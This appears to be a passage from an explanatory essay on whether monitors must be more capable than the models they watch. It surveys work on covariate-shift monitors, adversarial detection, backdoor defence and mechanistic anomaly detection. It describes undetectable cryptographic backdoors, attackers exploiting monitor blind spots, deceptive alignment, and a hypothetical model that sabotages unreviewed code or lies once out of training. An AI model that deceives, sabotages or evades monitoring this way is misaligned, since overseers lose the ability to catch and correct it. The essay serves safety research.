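The algorithm limits errors because the correct rule is in C and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs, the search in step 2 could have found the correct rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm limits rejections because it never rejects a training input, and a fairly simple monitor that rejects none of n normal inputs will rarely reject new normal inputs.

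An ordinary learner for C can carry out the search. The developer gives it each training example n + 1 times with h's label, and each accepted deployed input once with the opposite of h's label. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on this artificial dataset is the c needed in step 2.

The finished monitor is therefore a collection of classifiers from the same class as the watched model, and it accepts an input only if they all agree with h. It needs no richer kind of rule than the model does. But it may have to run up to 100 of these classifiers on every input, so it can need far more computation than the model.

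### The cost in examples

Rejectron's error and rejection rates both fall as √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of labelled examples. An ordinary classifier's error rate falls as d/n when the labels are noiseless. With a VC dimension of 10, reaching rates of about 1% therefore takes on the order of 100,000 labelled examples with Rejectron and 1,000 with an ordinary classifier, ignoring constants. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included, guaranteeing at most 1% rejections and 2% errors takes about 14 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled deployed inputs.

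Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate in general. To illustrate their construction, suppose there are 800,000 equally likely normal inputs, of which 10 have the answer "yes". All 10 are among a particular 2,828 inputs, and every deployed input comes from those 2,828. After 100,000 training examples, the learner has seen only about 12% of the 2,828 and has no information about the rest. Rejecting all the unseen ones rejects 0.31% of normal inputs. Answering "no" on them gets 0.31% of the deployed inputs wrong, and answering "yes" is much worse. If the deployed inputs were normal, answering "no" would be wrong on only about one in 90,000 inputs.

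Unlimited unlabelled data wouldn't help in this construction, because even a learner that knew exactly which inputs occur in deployment wouldn't know their labels. A second construction shows that if an adversary can choose the deployed batch after seeing the classifier, the batch must also be large, on the order of d/ε².

An ordinary classifier also needs order d/ε² examples when its training labels are noisy. Many developers have imperfect labels, so they already need about as much data as coping with any change in the inputs requires. However, coping with noisy labels and changed inputs together is much harder. If the best classifier in C has an error of η on both training and deployed inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections add up to less than √(η/8), however much data it has. For an η of 1%, this floor is 3.5%. With the same η and unlimited data, Rejectron's proved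 guarantee allows errors of up to 30% and rejections of up to 57%, which is close to useless.

### A monitor built without labels

Rejectron needs the training labels, but a variant, URejectron, needs only the unlabelled inputs from training and deployment. A developer can therefore build URejectron separately and attach it to any classifier in C that was trained on the same inputs and fits its training data. In each round, URejectron looks for *two* classifiers in C that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many of the deployment inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree.

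The guarantee is nearly the same as Rejectron's, but the search is harder because it requires a learner for the class of disagreements between pairs of classifiers, which is richer than C. For instance, if C consists of intervals, two intervals can disagree on two separate stretches of the line. A monitor that works without labels therefore needs a somewhat richer set of rules than the model it watches. It may also reject inputs unnecessarily, since it can't use the labels to rule out any pairs.

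Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest version on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 pictures of eight lower-case letters. Half of the deployed batch was normal. The other half came from an adversary who had found one misclassified picture of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it by slightly changing a single pixel. The monitor was a classifier trained to distinguish the batch from the training pictures. With a suitable threshold, both a random forest and a small neural network kept errors low while rejecting few normal pictures.

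They compared this with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without access to the deployed batch. Its error rate was 76.8% on the adversary's batch. When the strange half of the batch was capital letters instead, its error rate was only 0.8%, because a capital letter is recognizably different even on its own.

### The cost in computation

Rejectron's search uses artificial labels that may not match any classifier in C, so it needs a learner that tolerates arbitrary noise. For many classes, learning with such noise seems to take far more computation than learning without it. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) examines how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. It proves that PQ learning is as hard as *reliable* learning, up to polynomial factors. A reliable learner must find a classifier that almost never answers "yes" wrongly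 and, among such classifiers, misses about as few true cases as possible. A developer can approximate a reliable learner by heavily penalizing false positives in an off-the-shelf classifier.

Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains h and then groups the inputs by h's answer. Within each group, it repeatedly trains reliable classifiers to distinguish deployed inputs from training inputs, and rejects inputs that clearly come from deployment.

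A simple example shows why the algorithm needs to divide the inputs. Let C contain every classifier that divides the plane by a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are two points on opposite sides of the origin, east and west, and the deployed inputs also include points to the north and south. The training labels give no information about the new points, so the monitor should reject them. But every line through the origin that avoids the points puts east and west on different sides, so no classifier in C can separate the training points from the new ones. After the algorithm divides the points by h's answer, one part contains, for example, east and north, which a line through the origin can separate.

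Kalai and Kanade also show that the extra computation varies greatly between classes. Suppose each string is labelled odd or even according to the number of 1s in a fixed but unknown subset of its bits. Any two labelled strings then determine the label of a third, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. If 1100 is labelled odd and 0110 is labelled even, then 1010 must be odd. The monitor accepts only strings that it can build from the training strings in this way, which it can check with simple algebra. The same algebra handles the 20-bit example in which every normal string has an even number of 1s.

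Conjunctions, rules that answer "yes" when every bit on some list is 1, appear much harder for PQ learning. An ordinary learner can start with every bit on the list and remove any that is 0 in a positive example. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also provide an efficient way to learn rules that answer "yes" when *any one* of several conjunctions holds, a problem that Kalai and Kanade note had been open since 1984. A watched model can therefore be easy to train even when a monitor with a guarantee against any change in the inputs is probably intractable to compute.

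### Accepting or rejecting the whole distribution

A developer may only want to know whether a model is safe to use in a new setting, such as another hospital. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a task for this case. The learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployed inputs, but it either rejects the whole deployed distribution or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must accept if the deployed distribution is the same as the training distribution, but it may reject any other, even if the change is harmless. If it accepts, the classifier's error on deployed inputs must be at most ε. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

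One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k coordinates. The learner rejects if any moment of the deployed inputs is far from its value in training. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose values are close on average over the training inputs. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, polynomials that are close on the training inputs are therefore also close on the deployed ones.

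The resulting monitor is just a table of averages, though the table can be large. With 100 coordinates and products of up to four of them, it has about 4.6 million entries. The method allows the deployed inputs to have any distribution, but it assumes that the training inputs have a convenient known distribution, such as a Gaussian, which is rarely true of real training data.

This task is no harder than PQ learning, since any PQ learner can perform it, but it can be far harder than ordinary learning. One example is learning monotone rules, in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". If all strings of d bits are equally likely in training, an ordinary learner needs time roughly 2^√d. Klivans and colleagues prove that, once d is large, an accept-or-reject learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or at least that many deployed inputs, a number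 that doubles with every 25 extra bits. The same bound applies to learning convex regions from Gaussian inputs. These results strongly support the view that a monitor can need much more data than the model it watches, since they hold even when the labels are perfect and the monitor gives only one verdict for the whole distribution.

### Discrepancy distance

The older approach to this problem is to measure how far the inputs have moved in ways that matter to the classifier. The discrepancy distance between P and Q, for a classifier h and a class C, is the largest value over all f in C of

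(share of inputs from Q on which h and f disagree) − (share of inputs from P on which h and f disagree)

Each f stands for a rule that might be correct. If the distance is small, a rule in C that mostly agrees with h in training cannot disagree with h much more often in deployment.

In the 20-bit example, suppose h answers with the first bit and C contains only h, its opposite, "always yes" and "always no". Scrambling the other 19 bits leaves the discrepancy distance at zero, because no classifier in C depends on them. If the first bit is 1 in 70% of deployed strings instead of 50%, h disagrees with "always no" on 70% of inputs instead of 50%, so the distance is 0.2. If C contained every possible classifier, the discrepancy distance would equal the total variation distance, and the monitor would again have to look for every change.

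The number of inputs needed to estimate the distance depends on the VC dimension of C, which is 2 for these four classifiers. With an ε of 0.1, a few hundred inputs are enough, while an identity test on all the strings needs about 100,000. So if the watched model comes from a narrow class, its monitor can be equally narrow, which weakens the argument based on the classifier that reads only one pixel.

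The discrepancy distance doesn't remove the argument entirely, because it is useful only if some classifier in C is accurate on both training and deployed inputs. The error on deployed inputs is at most the training error plus the discrepancy distance plus λ, the lowest sum of training and deployed error that any single classifier in C achieves. If the deployed inputs are static instead of photographs, no classifier based on one pixel is accurate on both, so λ is large. Nobody can estimate λ without labels for deployed inputs.

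The distance can also be intractable to compute, because it is defined as a maximum over every classifier in C. According to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms take exponential time even when C consists of linear boundaries or decision trees. They introduced the accept-or-reject task partly to avoid this computation.

### Results from November 2026

The original guarantee for accept-or-reject learning with noisy labels was weak. It allowed an error as high as the sum of λ, the lowest training error in C, and ε. If the inputs haven't changed and the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10% and the guarantee allows 15%, although an ordinary learner would get close to 5%.

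Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a stricter requirement. For every f in C, the share of deployed inputs on which h and f disagree may exceed f's training error by at most ε. This requirement can be checked without labels from deployment, and it lowers the allowed error to λ + ε, or just over 10% in the example. Any learner that meets it can also be used to build an ordinary noise-tolerant learner, which was not true of the older definition.

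Stavropoulos also finds that the Rademacher complexity of C determines the number of examples needed. One computes it by labeling each of m training inputs with a coin flip, finding the classifier in C whose answers correlate best with the labels, and averaging that correlation over many repetitions. If the complexity falls to ε at some m, order m examples are enough, apart from factors that depend on ε. If it is still above a constant multiple of ε at m, the learner needs at least order √m examples.

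Ordinary learning from a known input distribution depends on a different quantity, which is never larger and can be much smaller. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and C contains every classifier that gives the same answer on at least 99% of them. An ordinary learner needs only a handful of labels to find the majority answer, and always giving that answer is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. But the deployed inputs might all come from the 10,000 exceptions, and the answer would then always be wrong. To rule this out, the monitor has to check whether deployed inputs are concentrated on *any* set of 10,000. It can do so by counting matching pairs, as an identity test does, but this takes hundreds of inputs, while the model needed only a handful. Among 500 deployed inputs, the monitor should find about 12 matching pairs if they come from 10,000 possibilities, and probably none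 if they come from the full million.

Stavropoulos's new lower bound on running time is less relevant to the comparison between monitor and model. For linear boundaries in d dimensions, with Gaussian training inputs and noisy labels, the running time must grow at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. The exponent in the previous bound grew only with log(1/ε), while the exponent for known algorithms is about 1/ε². The new bound covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does. But Stavropoulos derives it from the difficulty of ordinary learning with noisy labels, which for the same boundaries already takes time with an exponent proportional to 1/ε². The bound therefore shows that a monitor with this guarantee is hard to build, but not that building it is harder than training the model.

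### Without any deployed inputs

On the first day of deployment, the monitor has no batch to examine and must learn from normal inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this is possible. To count as learning, a method's error must approach the lowest possible for its class of detectors as the number of normal examples grows. The same rate must hold for every permitted combination of normal and anomalous distributions.

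If normal and anomalous inputs may overlap, no method can do this. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the anomalies lie either all below 0.1 or all above 0.9. The best detector rejects only the end that contains the anomalies, but the normal examples are the same in both cases, so they don't show which end that is. Rejecting both ends rejects twice as many normal inputs as necessary, and the anomalies could equally have been in the middle.

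Forbidding overlap isn't always enough. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, the problem is learnable for detectors based on standard fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs always satisfy this condition, but there can be far too many of them to learn from in practice. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so a detector that has to see most of the normal ones will never finish training. Other conditions are more useful, such as having only finitely many candidates for the distribution of normal inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere.

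In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) get more encouraging results by not requiring the same rate in every case. In their *non-uniform* version, the method must eventually succeed in every permitted case, but the number of examples may depend on the case. The table gives their main results.

| What the developer can assume | Does some method eventually succeed in every case? | Is one sample size enough for all cases? |
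|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and either the normal or the anomalous inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No |

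In the case with a gap, a very simple monitor can accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an anomaly, because no anomaly is that close to a normal input. It raises false alarms in parts of the normal region that the training examples don't yet cover, but the developer can measure how often by testing it on new normal inputs, and can keep collecting examples until the rate is low enough. No sample size fixed in advance is always sufficient, because the normal region might consist of any number of distant clusters.

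Even a bounded region can require a great many examples. Suppose the normal region lies in a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.5. If the developer divides the cube into cells small enough for one example to cover a whole cell, there are 9 cells in two dimensions and about 280 million in ten. The developer also has to know τ. Whether there is a gap depends on how the system represents its inputs. For example, an encoder that places dogs among cats leaves no gap between them.

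A finite VC dimension guarantees that ordinary learning is possible, but it isn't enough here. Garov and Chaudhuri construct a family of cases with a VC dimension of 1 in which no method succeeds, even non-uniformly.

### Applying the theorems to a large model

The guarantees for PQ learning are hard to apply to a large neural network. A network with a billion parameters can have a VC dimension of a billion or more. With a dimension of a billion and an ε of 1%, the d/ε² rule gives 10 trillion labelled examples, and the rule for ordinary learning gives 100 billion. Neither number is a realistic estimate, because large networks often learn a task from far fewer than 100 billion examples. The ratio between the two numbers, 1/ε, might be a better guide to how many times more examples a monitor needs, but nobody has proved that it holds for such networks.

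A language model also doesn't meet many of the theorems' assumptions. A text prompt may have many acceptable answers, and no developer can name a class of manageable size that contains the correct rule. The guarantee also applies only while deployed inputs come from the same Q as the batch, so the developer needs a new batch whenever the traffic changes. Even when every assumption holds, an ε of 1% permits 1,000 wrong answers in every 100,000 inputs and doesn't limit how harmful they may be.

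## When an adversary chooses the inputs

If an adversary chooses the inputs, the few errors that a guarantee permits can all fall where they do the most harm. Vafa (2026) points out in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, that accuracy measures a model's average performance, so an accurate model can still be wrong on the particular input somebody cares about.

A monitor's recall is also an average. If a monitor flags 99.9% of anomalous inputs, one in a thousand accidental anomalies gets through. But an adversary who sends a thousand different inputs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of passing, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, unless the operator blocks the adversary after the first few flags.

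The adversary can also exploit any difference between what the monitor tracks and what the watched model responds to. Accidents may rarely produce a change that lies entirely in the monitor's blind spot, like the unread bit in the 20-bit example, but an adversary will look for one. This is a new argument for yes, because the monitor now has to keep up with the model on everything that could cause harm. (Rejectron's guarantee does hold against an adversary who picks the deployed batch, but it needs the batch and still allows a small share of errors.)

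### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Classifiers that resist such changes have been very hard to build, so many researchers have tried to detect the changed inputs instead, assuming that detection is easier. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection isn't much easier, at least in one sense.

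Tramèr's "detector" is a classifier that may also reject an input, so it corresponds to the watched model and its monitor combined. A detector is robust at distance ε around a normal input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. A classifier that can't reject is robust at ε if it correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr's theorem is that anyone with a detector robust at ε can build a classifier that can't reject and is robust at ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

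Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

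The reverse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can reject x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker has moved x by up to ε, the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so if it labels x̂ wrongly, the two labels differ and the detector rejects x̂. (This direction needs a midpoint to exist. It does for changes in pixel brightness, but not for a change of one character in a text.)

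The new classifier is too slow to be practical. For a 32-by-32-pixel color photograph and an ε of 8 brightness steps out of 255, each of the 3,072 coordinates can take up to nine values within ε/2, so the number of images in an exhaustive search can be 2,932 digits long. The theorem therefore allows a robust monitor to use far less compute than a robust classifier.

The construction turns an already trained detector into a classifier by adding only a search when an input arrives, so the classifier needs no further training examples. Robust detection at ε therefore takes at least as many examples as robust classification at ε/2. Tramèr cites a proof that, for a simple problem with Gaussian classes, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. For such a problem, a monitor for an ordinary classifier would need more training data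 than the classifier itself.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy was 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of attacks, not on attacks designed against that detector, and later researchers broke several of these detectors. Another detector's results covered changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one picture to the nearest picture of a different digit, which lets an attacker swap one digit for another.

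Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematically certified robustness closely matched the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 brightness steps, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8.

Tramèr's argument casts doubt on the other results but doesn't disprove them, since nobody has ruled out that unlimited computation could make classifiers much more robust. The theorem also needs a measure of distance between inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker who pastes a patch onto an image, or one who can send any input, as most users of a language model can.

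### A game with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a modification to a model that changes its behavior on inputs containing a secret trigger and on almost no others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies when a monitor can recognize the trigger as it arrives. The paper defines a game for a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

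1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x* and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to determine which.

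The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives and can draw more inputs from the distribution, but never sees the other function. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which the two differ. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could only guess.

The defender in this game has to judge only one input. Searching a model for a backdoor without being given an input is harder. Christiano and colleagues avoid that version because of a 2022 proof that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient inspection of the model. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers patches of fixed pixels that make a network give the same answer whatever the rest of the image shows. It proves that deciding whether a network has such a patch is complete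 for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems widely thought to be harder than NP.

With unlimited computation, the best defender fails with probability proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing. This defender trains a new function on a modest number of the given function's answers, repeats this many times with fresh samples, and flags the input if most of the new functions disagree with the given one on it. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new functions mostly resemble f even when the defender was given f*.

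For example, if d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each new function trains on 200,000 samples, which have at most a 20% chance of including an affected input. With about 1,400 new functions, the defender's chance of failure is roughly 0.2% under the proof's bounds. The defender doesn't need a better class of functions than the attacker used, but it needs an enormous amount of computation. An appendix gives an alternative that needs less computation and does nearly as well, which is to draw one random function from among those close to the given one.

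No defender can do much better. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class contains every way of labelling them, so that d is 1,000. The attacker labels the inputs at random and then flips the label of the trigger. The result is also a random labelling, so it gives the defender no evidence of the backdoor, even though the backdoor affects only one input in a thousand.

A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the theorem protects it only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that this may be enough for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly when it finds signs that training is over. If the bad behavior were more common, ordinary training would probably encounter and remove it. But ARC doubts that the retraining defense would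 carry over to this case, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning instead of chance, and retraining might produce the same problem again.

### Detection, learning and obfuscation

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. The defender uses the efficient learner in the retraining strategy.

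A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but the attacker can't find two that nearly agree, so there is no backdoor to detect. The researchers acknowledge that this example is contrived. In a second version, each function can have one exceptional input, so backdoors do exist, but the defender can read that input directly from the function's description. The researchers haven't found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

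Some classes have no efficient defense. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit that changes its output on a single input, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The defender has the circuit's full description and may run for far longer than the circuit does, so a monitor can have much more computation than the model it watches and still fail. With the attacker's secret key, however, it would succeed easily. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, and suggests that a developer who can observe the whole training process may have the equivalent of the key.

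The LessWrong post *safe distillation with a powerful untrusted ai* describes a related proposal, in which a checker can query the correct function before deployment and afterwards ask an untrusted AI with unlimited computation for help. The AI has to prove each answer, using protocols in which a weak verifier can catch a false proof. An efficient checker can then flag a randomly placed bad input in any circuit of polynomial size, and it flags at most 1% of inputs if the circuit is correct and the AI is honest. The checker can be much weaker than the AI it relies on, but the scheme is impractical because the AI may have to do impossibly long computations and must keep supplying proofs after deployment.

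### Decision trees and other easy cases

Decision trees are the best evidence in Christiano and colleagues' paper that a monitor doesn't always have to be more capable than the system it watches. A decision tree reads one bit of the input, goes left or right depending on its value, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The monitor counts the different bits the tree reads and flags the input if there are too many.

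Suppose every input is equally likely and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf reached after reading k bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs. The monitor flags any input for which the tree reads 17 bits or more. Each such leaf receives fewer than one input in 100,000, and there are at most 1,000 of them, so the false positive rate is below 1%.

The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the original tree reads j bits on the trigger and the backdoored tree reads k, these inputs make up at least 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs. If the backdoor affects at most one input in ten billion, j + k must be at least 34. The original tree reads 16 bits or fewer on at least 99% of inputs, and since the trigger was chosen at random, it probably does so on the trigger too. The backdoored tree must then read at least 18 bits, so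 the monitor flags the trigger.

This monitor needs no training examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Any method that relearns the tree takes far longer. But the monitor needs access to the path each input takes through the tree, and the proof assumes that the input bits are independent. If the bits of real inputs are strongly correlated, those inputs may reach a leaf far down the tree quite often.

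Christiano and colleagues call a defense *mechanistic* if, like this one, it examines how the function reached its answer. (Researchers also use backdoors to test monitors that check whether a model answers for its usual reasons.) They show how such a defense can fail with an example Thomas Read found using Boolean formulas. The original formula takes 20-bit inputs and outputs "yes" if the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs "yes" on a trigger input, nineteen 1s followed by a 0. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula contains a part that is true for only two of the 1,048,576 inputs, which a monitor could notice. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

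Vafa describes another case in which checking an answer takes much less work than learning the task. To add 595 and 1,431 on a calculator that has occasional bugs, one can pick a random number r, add 595 + r to 1,431 − r, repeat with other values of r, and take the most common result. This works as long as the bugs don't affect most of the pairs with that total.

The same idea works for polynomials, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Suppose the correct answer is a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables, and the model is wrong on at most one input in 15. To check the model's answer at a point, the monitor draws a random line through the point and queries the model at five other points on the line. Along the line, the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree 4 in one variable. Five values determine such a polynomial, so the monitor can calculate what the answer at the original point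 should be. Each of the five points is random on its own, so the chance that the model is wrong on any of them is at most a third. A majority vote over 101 lines is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

This takes 505 calls to the model. The polynomial has about 4.6 million coefficients, and learning it would take about as many examples. The check also works on inputs an adversary chose, since the lines are random whatever the input is. Few real tasks have such a convenient structure, though.

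### Backdoors from poisoned labels

An attacker who can't rewrite a model directly may be able to slip examples into its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a backdoor installed only through the labels of such examples can't have the cryptographic protection that makes some circuits impossible to defend. The reason is that if training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good trigger detector.

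Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models started from the same points, trained on the same number of examples, and reached 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule that depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, so both the attack and the defense failed.

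For this kind of backdoor, the monitor needs no more data than the attacker used and can be the same size as the watched model. The difficulty is getting labelled examples of triggers. In another test, a trigger had to contain every string on a secret list. Kaneko used an existing search tool to probe the backdoored model for likely triggers. With lists of three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within the 10,000 examples allowed.

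### Filters outside the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no input filter that uses much less compute than the model can be reliable.

This result supports the view that a monitor that uses less compute than a model can't always protect it. But it is a theorem about specially built models, whose behavior Ball and colleagues call contrived. It doesn't show whether ordinary training produces models with this property, or how often. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have later led to real attacks. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence about any particular model.

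The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out a monitor that reads the model's activations, as the Mahalanobis detectors do. It also doesn't show that a filter must be more capable than the model, because it excludes only filters that run much faster.

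## Checking whether a model answers for its usual reasons

Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC, November 2022) proposes a monitor that examines the watched model's internals. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The developer finds out why the model behaves as it does on trusted data. On each new input, the monitor then checks whether the model is behaving that way for the same reason. Mark Xu developed the idea with Christiano, and Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes the hope as catching bad behavior without having to know exactly what it looks like.

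A monitor of this kind doesn't need to know the whole distribution of inputs, so the main argument that a monitor must be more capable than its model doesn't apply to it. But someone has to understand the model, which may be harder than knowing the distribution.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's example is an AI system that predicts what a set of cameras will show over the next hour in a vault containing a diamond. Its owners could use it to pick a plan for guarding the diamond, choosing one for which it predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. But it will make the same prediction for a plan that ends with a fake diamond in the vault, or with somebody tampering with the cameras.

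The proposed solution has three steps.

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and its inputs, of why it predicts a diamond in these situations.
3. When it predicts a diamond in a new situation, test whether the same explanation applies.

Suppose the predictor works by simulating physics. In the trusted situations, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture still stays the same, but the old explanation fails because the atoms have changed. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

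### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

Christiano states the general problem using a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted data, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f], for reasons the developer has explained. Given a new input x*, the monitor has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from those reasons and how much from new ones.

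This is different from asking whether x* is an outlier, and *MAD Agenda*, an independent research plan on the same problem, also stresses the distinction. A model may handle a strange input in its usual way. If a language model answers a harmless request in Swahili just as it would in English, its behavior is not anomalous. A model may also handle an ordinary input in an unusual way. For instance, it might respond to a routine request to fix a bug with sabotaged code because it has worked out that nobody will review it, and no score for the request alone would reveal this.

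This approach can also miss anomalous inputs. The classifier that looks only at the first pixel handles an image of static exactly as it handles a photograph, so a monitor that checks its reasons would find nothing unusual. Christiano is less worried about a model that is simply mistaken, because the developer can correct it with further training after discovering the mistake. He intends his proposal for models that understand the situation well and produce a reassuring output anyway.

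### How the monitor would use an explanation

A predictor may have many reasons to predict a safe-looking diamond, and a complete explanation may include a little tampering even if the developer chose the training data carefully. To allow for this, Christiano's rule has the developer pick a small share ε that should exceed the combined share of all the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking cases in training might then be the complete set of good reasons. The monitor flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain the prediction.

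Suppose that in 95% of the safe-looking cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 4.99% the lock stopped a robber, and in 0.01% the robber tampered with the cameras. Let ε be 0.1%.

- If the diamond appears safe because of tampering, the monitor flags the input. The other two reasons account for 99.99% of the training cases between them, which is enough, and they don't explain this one.
- If the lock stopped a robber, the monitor doesn't flag the input. Without the lock, the remaining reasons cover only 95.01% of cases, so every large enough set includes it.

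The rule works only if each good reason is more common than ε. With a thousand equally common reasons and the same ε, the monitor could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every input.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano applied the rule to a deceptive model that considers on every input whether to tell the truth, and in training always decides that it should. An explanation that replaces this step with a fixed "yes" accounts for everything the model did in training but not for its first lie, so the monitor flags the lie. The operator can then shut the system down, have a slow and trustworthy process judge the case, and retrain the model. Christiano conceded that this would be inadequate in some high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

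The monitor may also flag good behavior. If the training data contains no attempted robberies and the AI later stops one with a clever defense, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the monitor may treat this like tampering. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is really there, its presence causes both readings, whether or not the AI had to defend it. A robber who has taken it must fake each reading separately. The monitor could therefore look for the common cause of the two readings and check that it is the diamond's presence.

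One commenter doubted that this would help with new achievements such as a cure for cancer, since a new drug can't work for the normal reason if no drug has worked before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, but the reason they are healthy can be new.

### The regress objection

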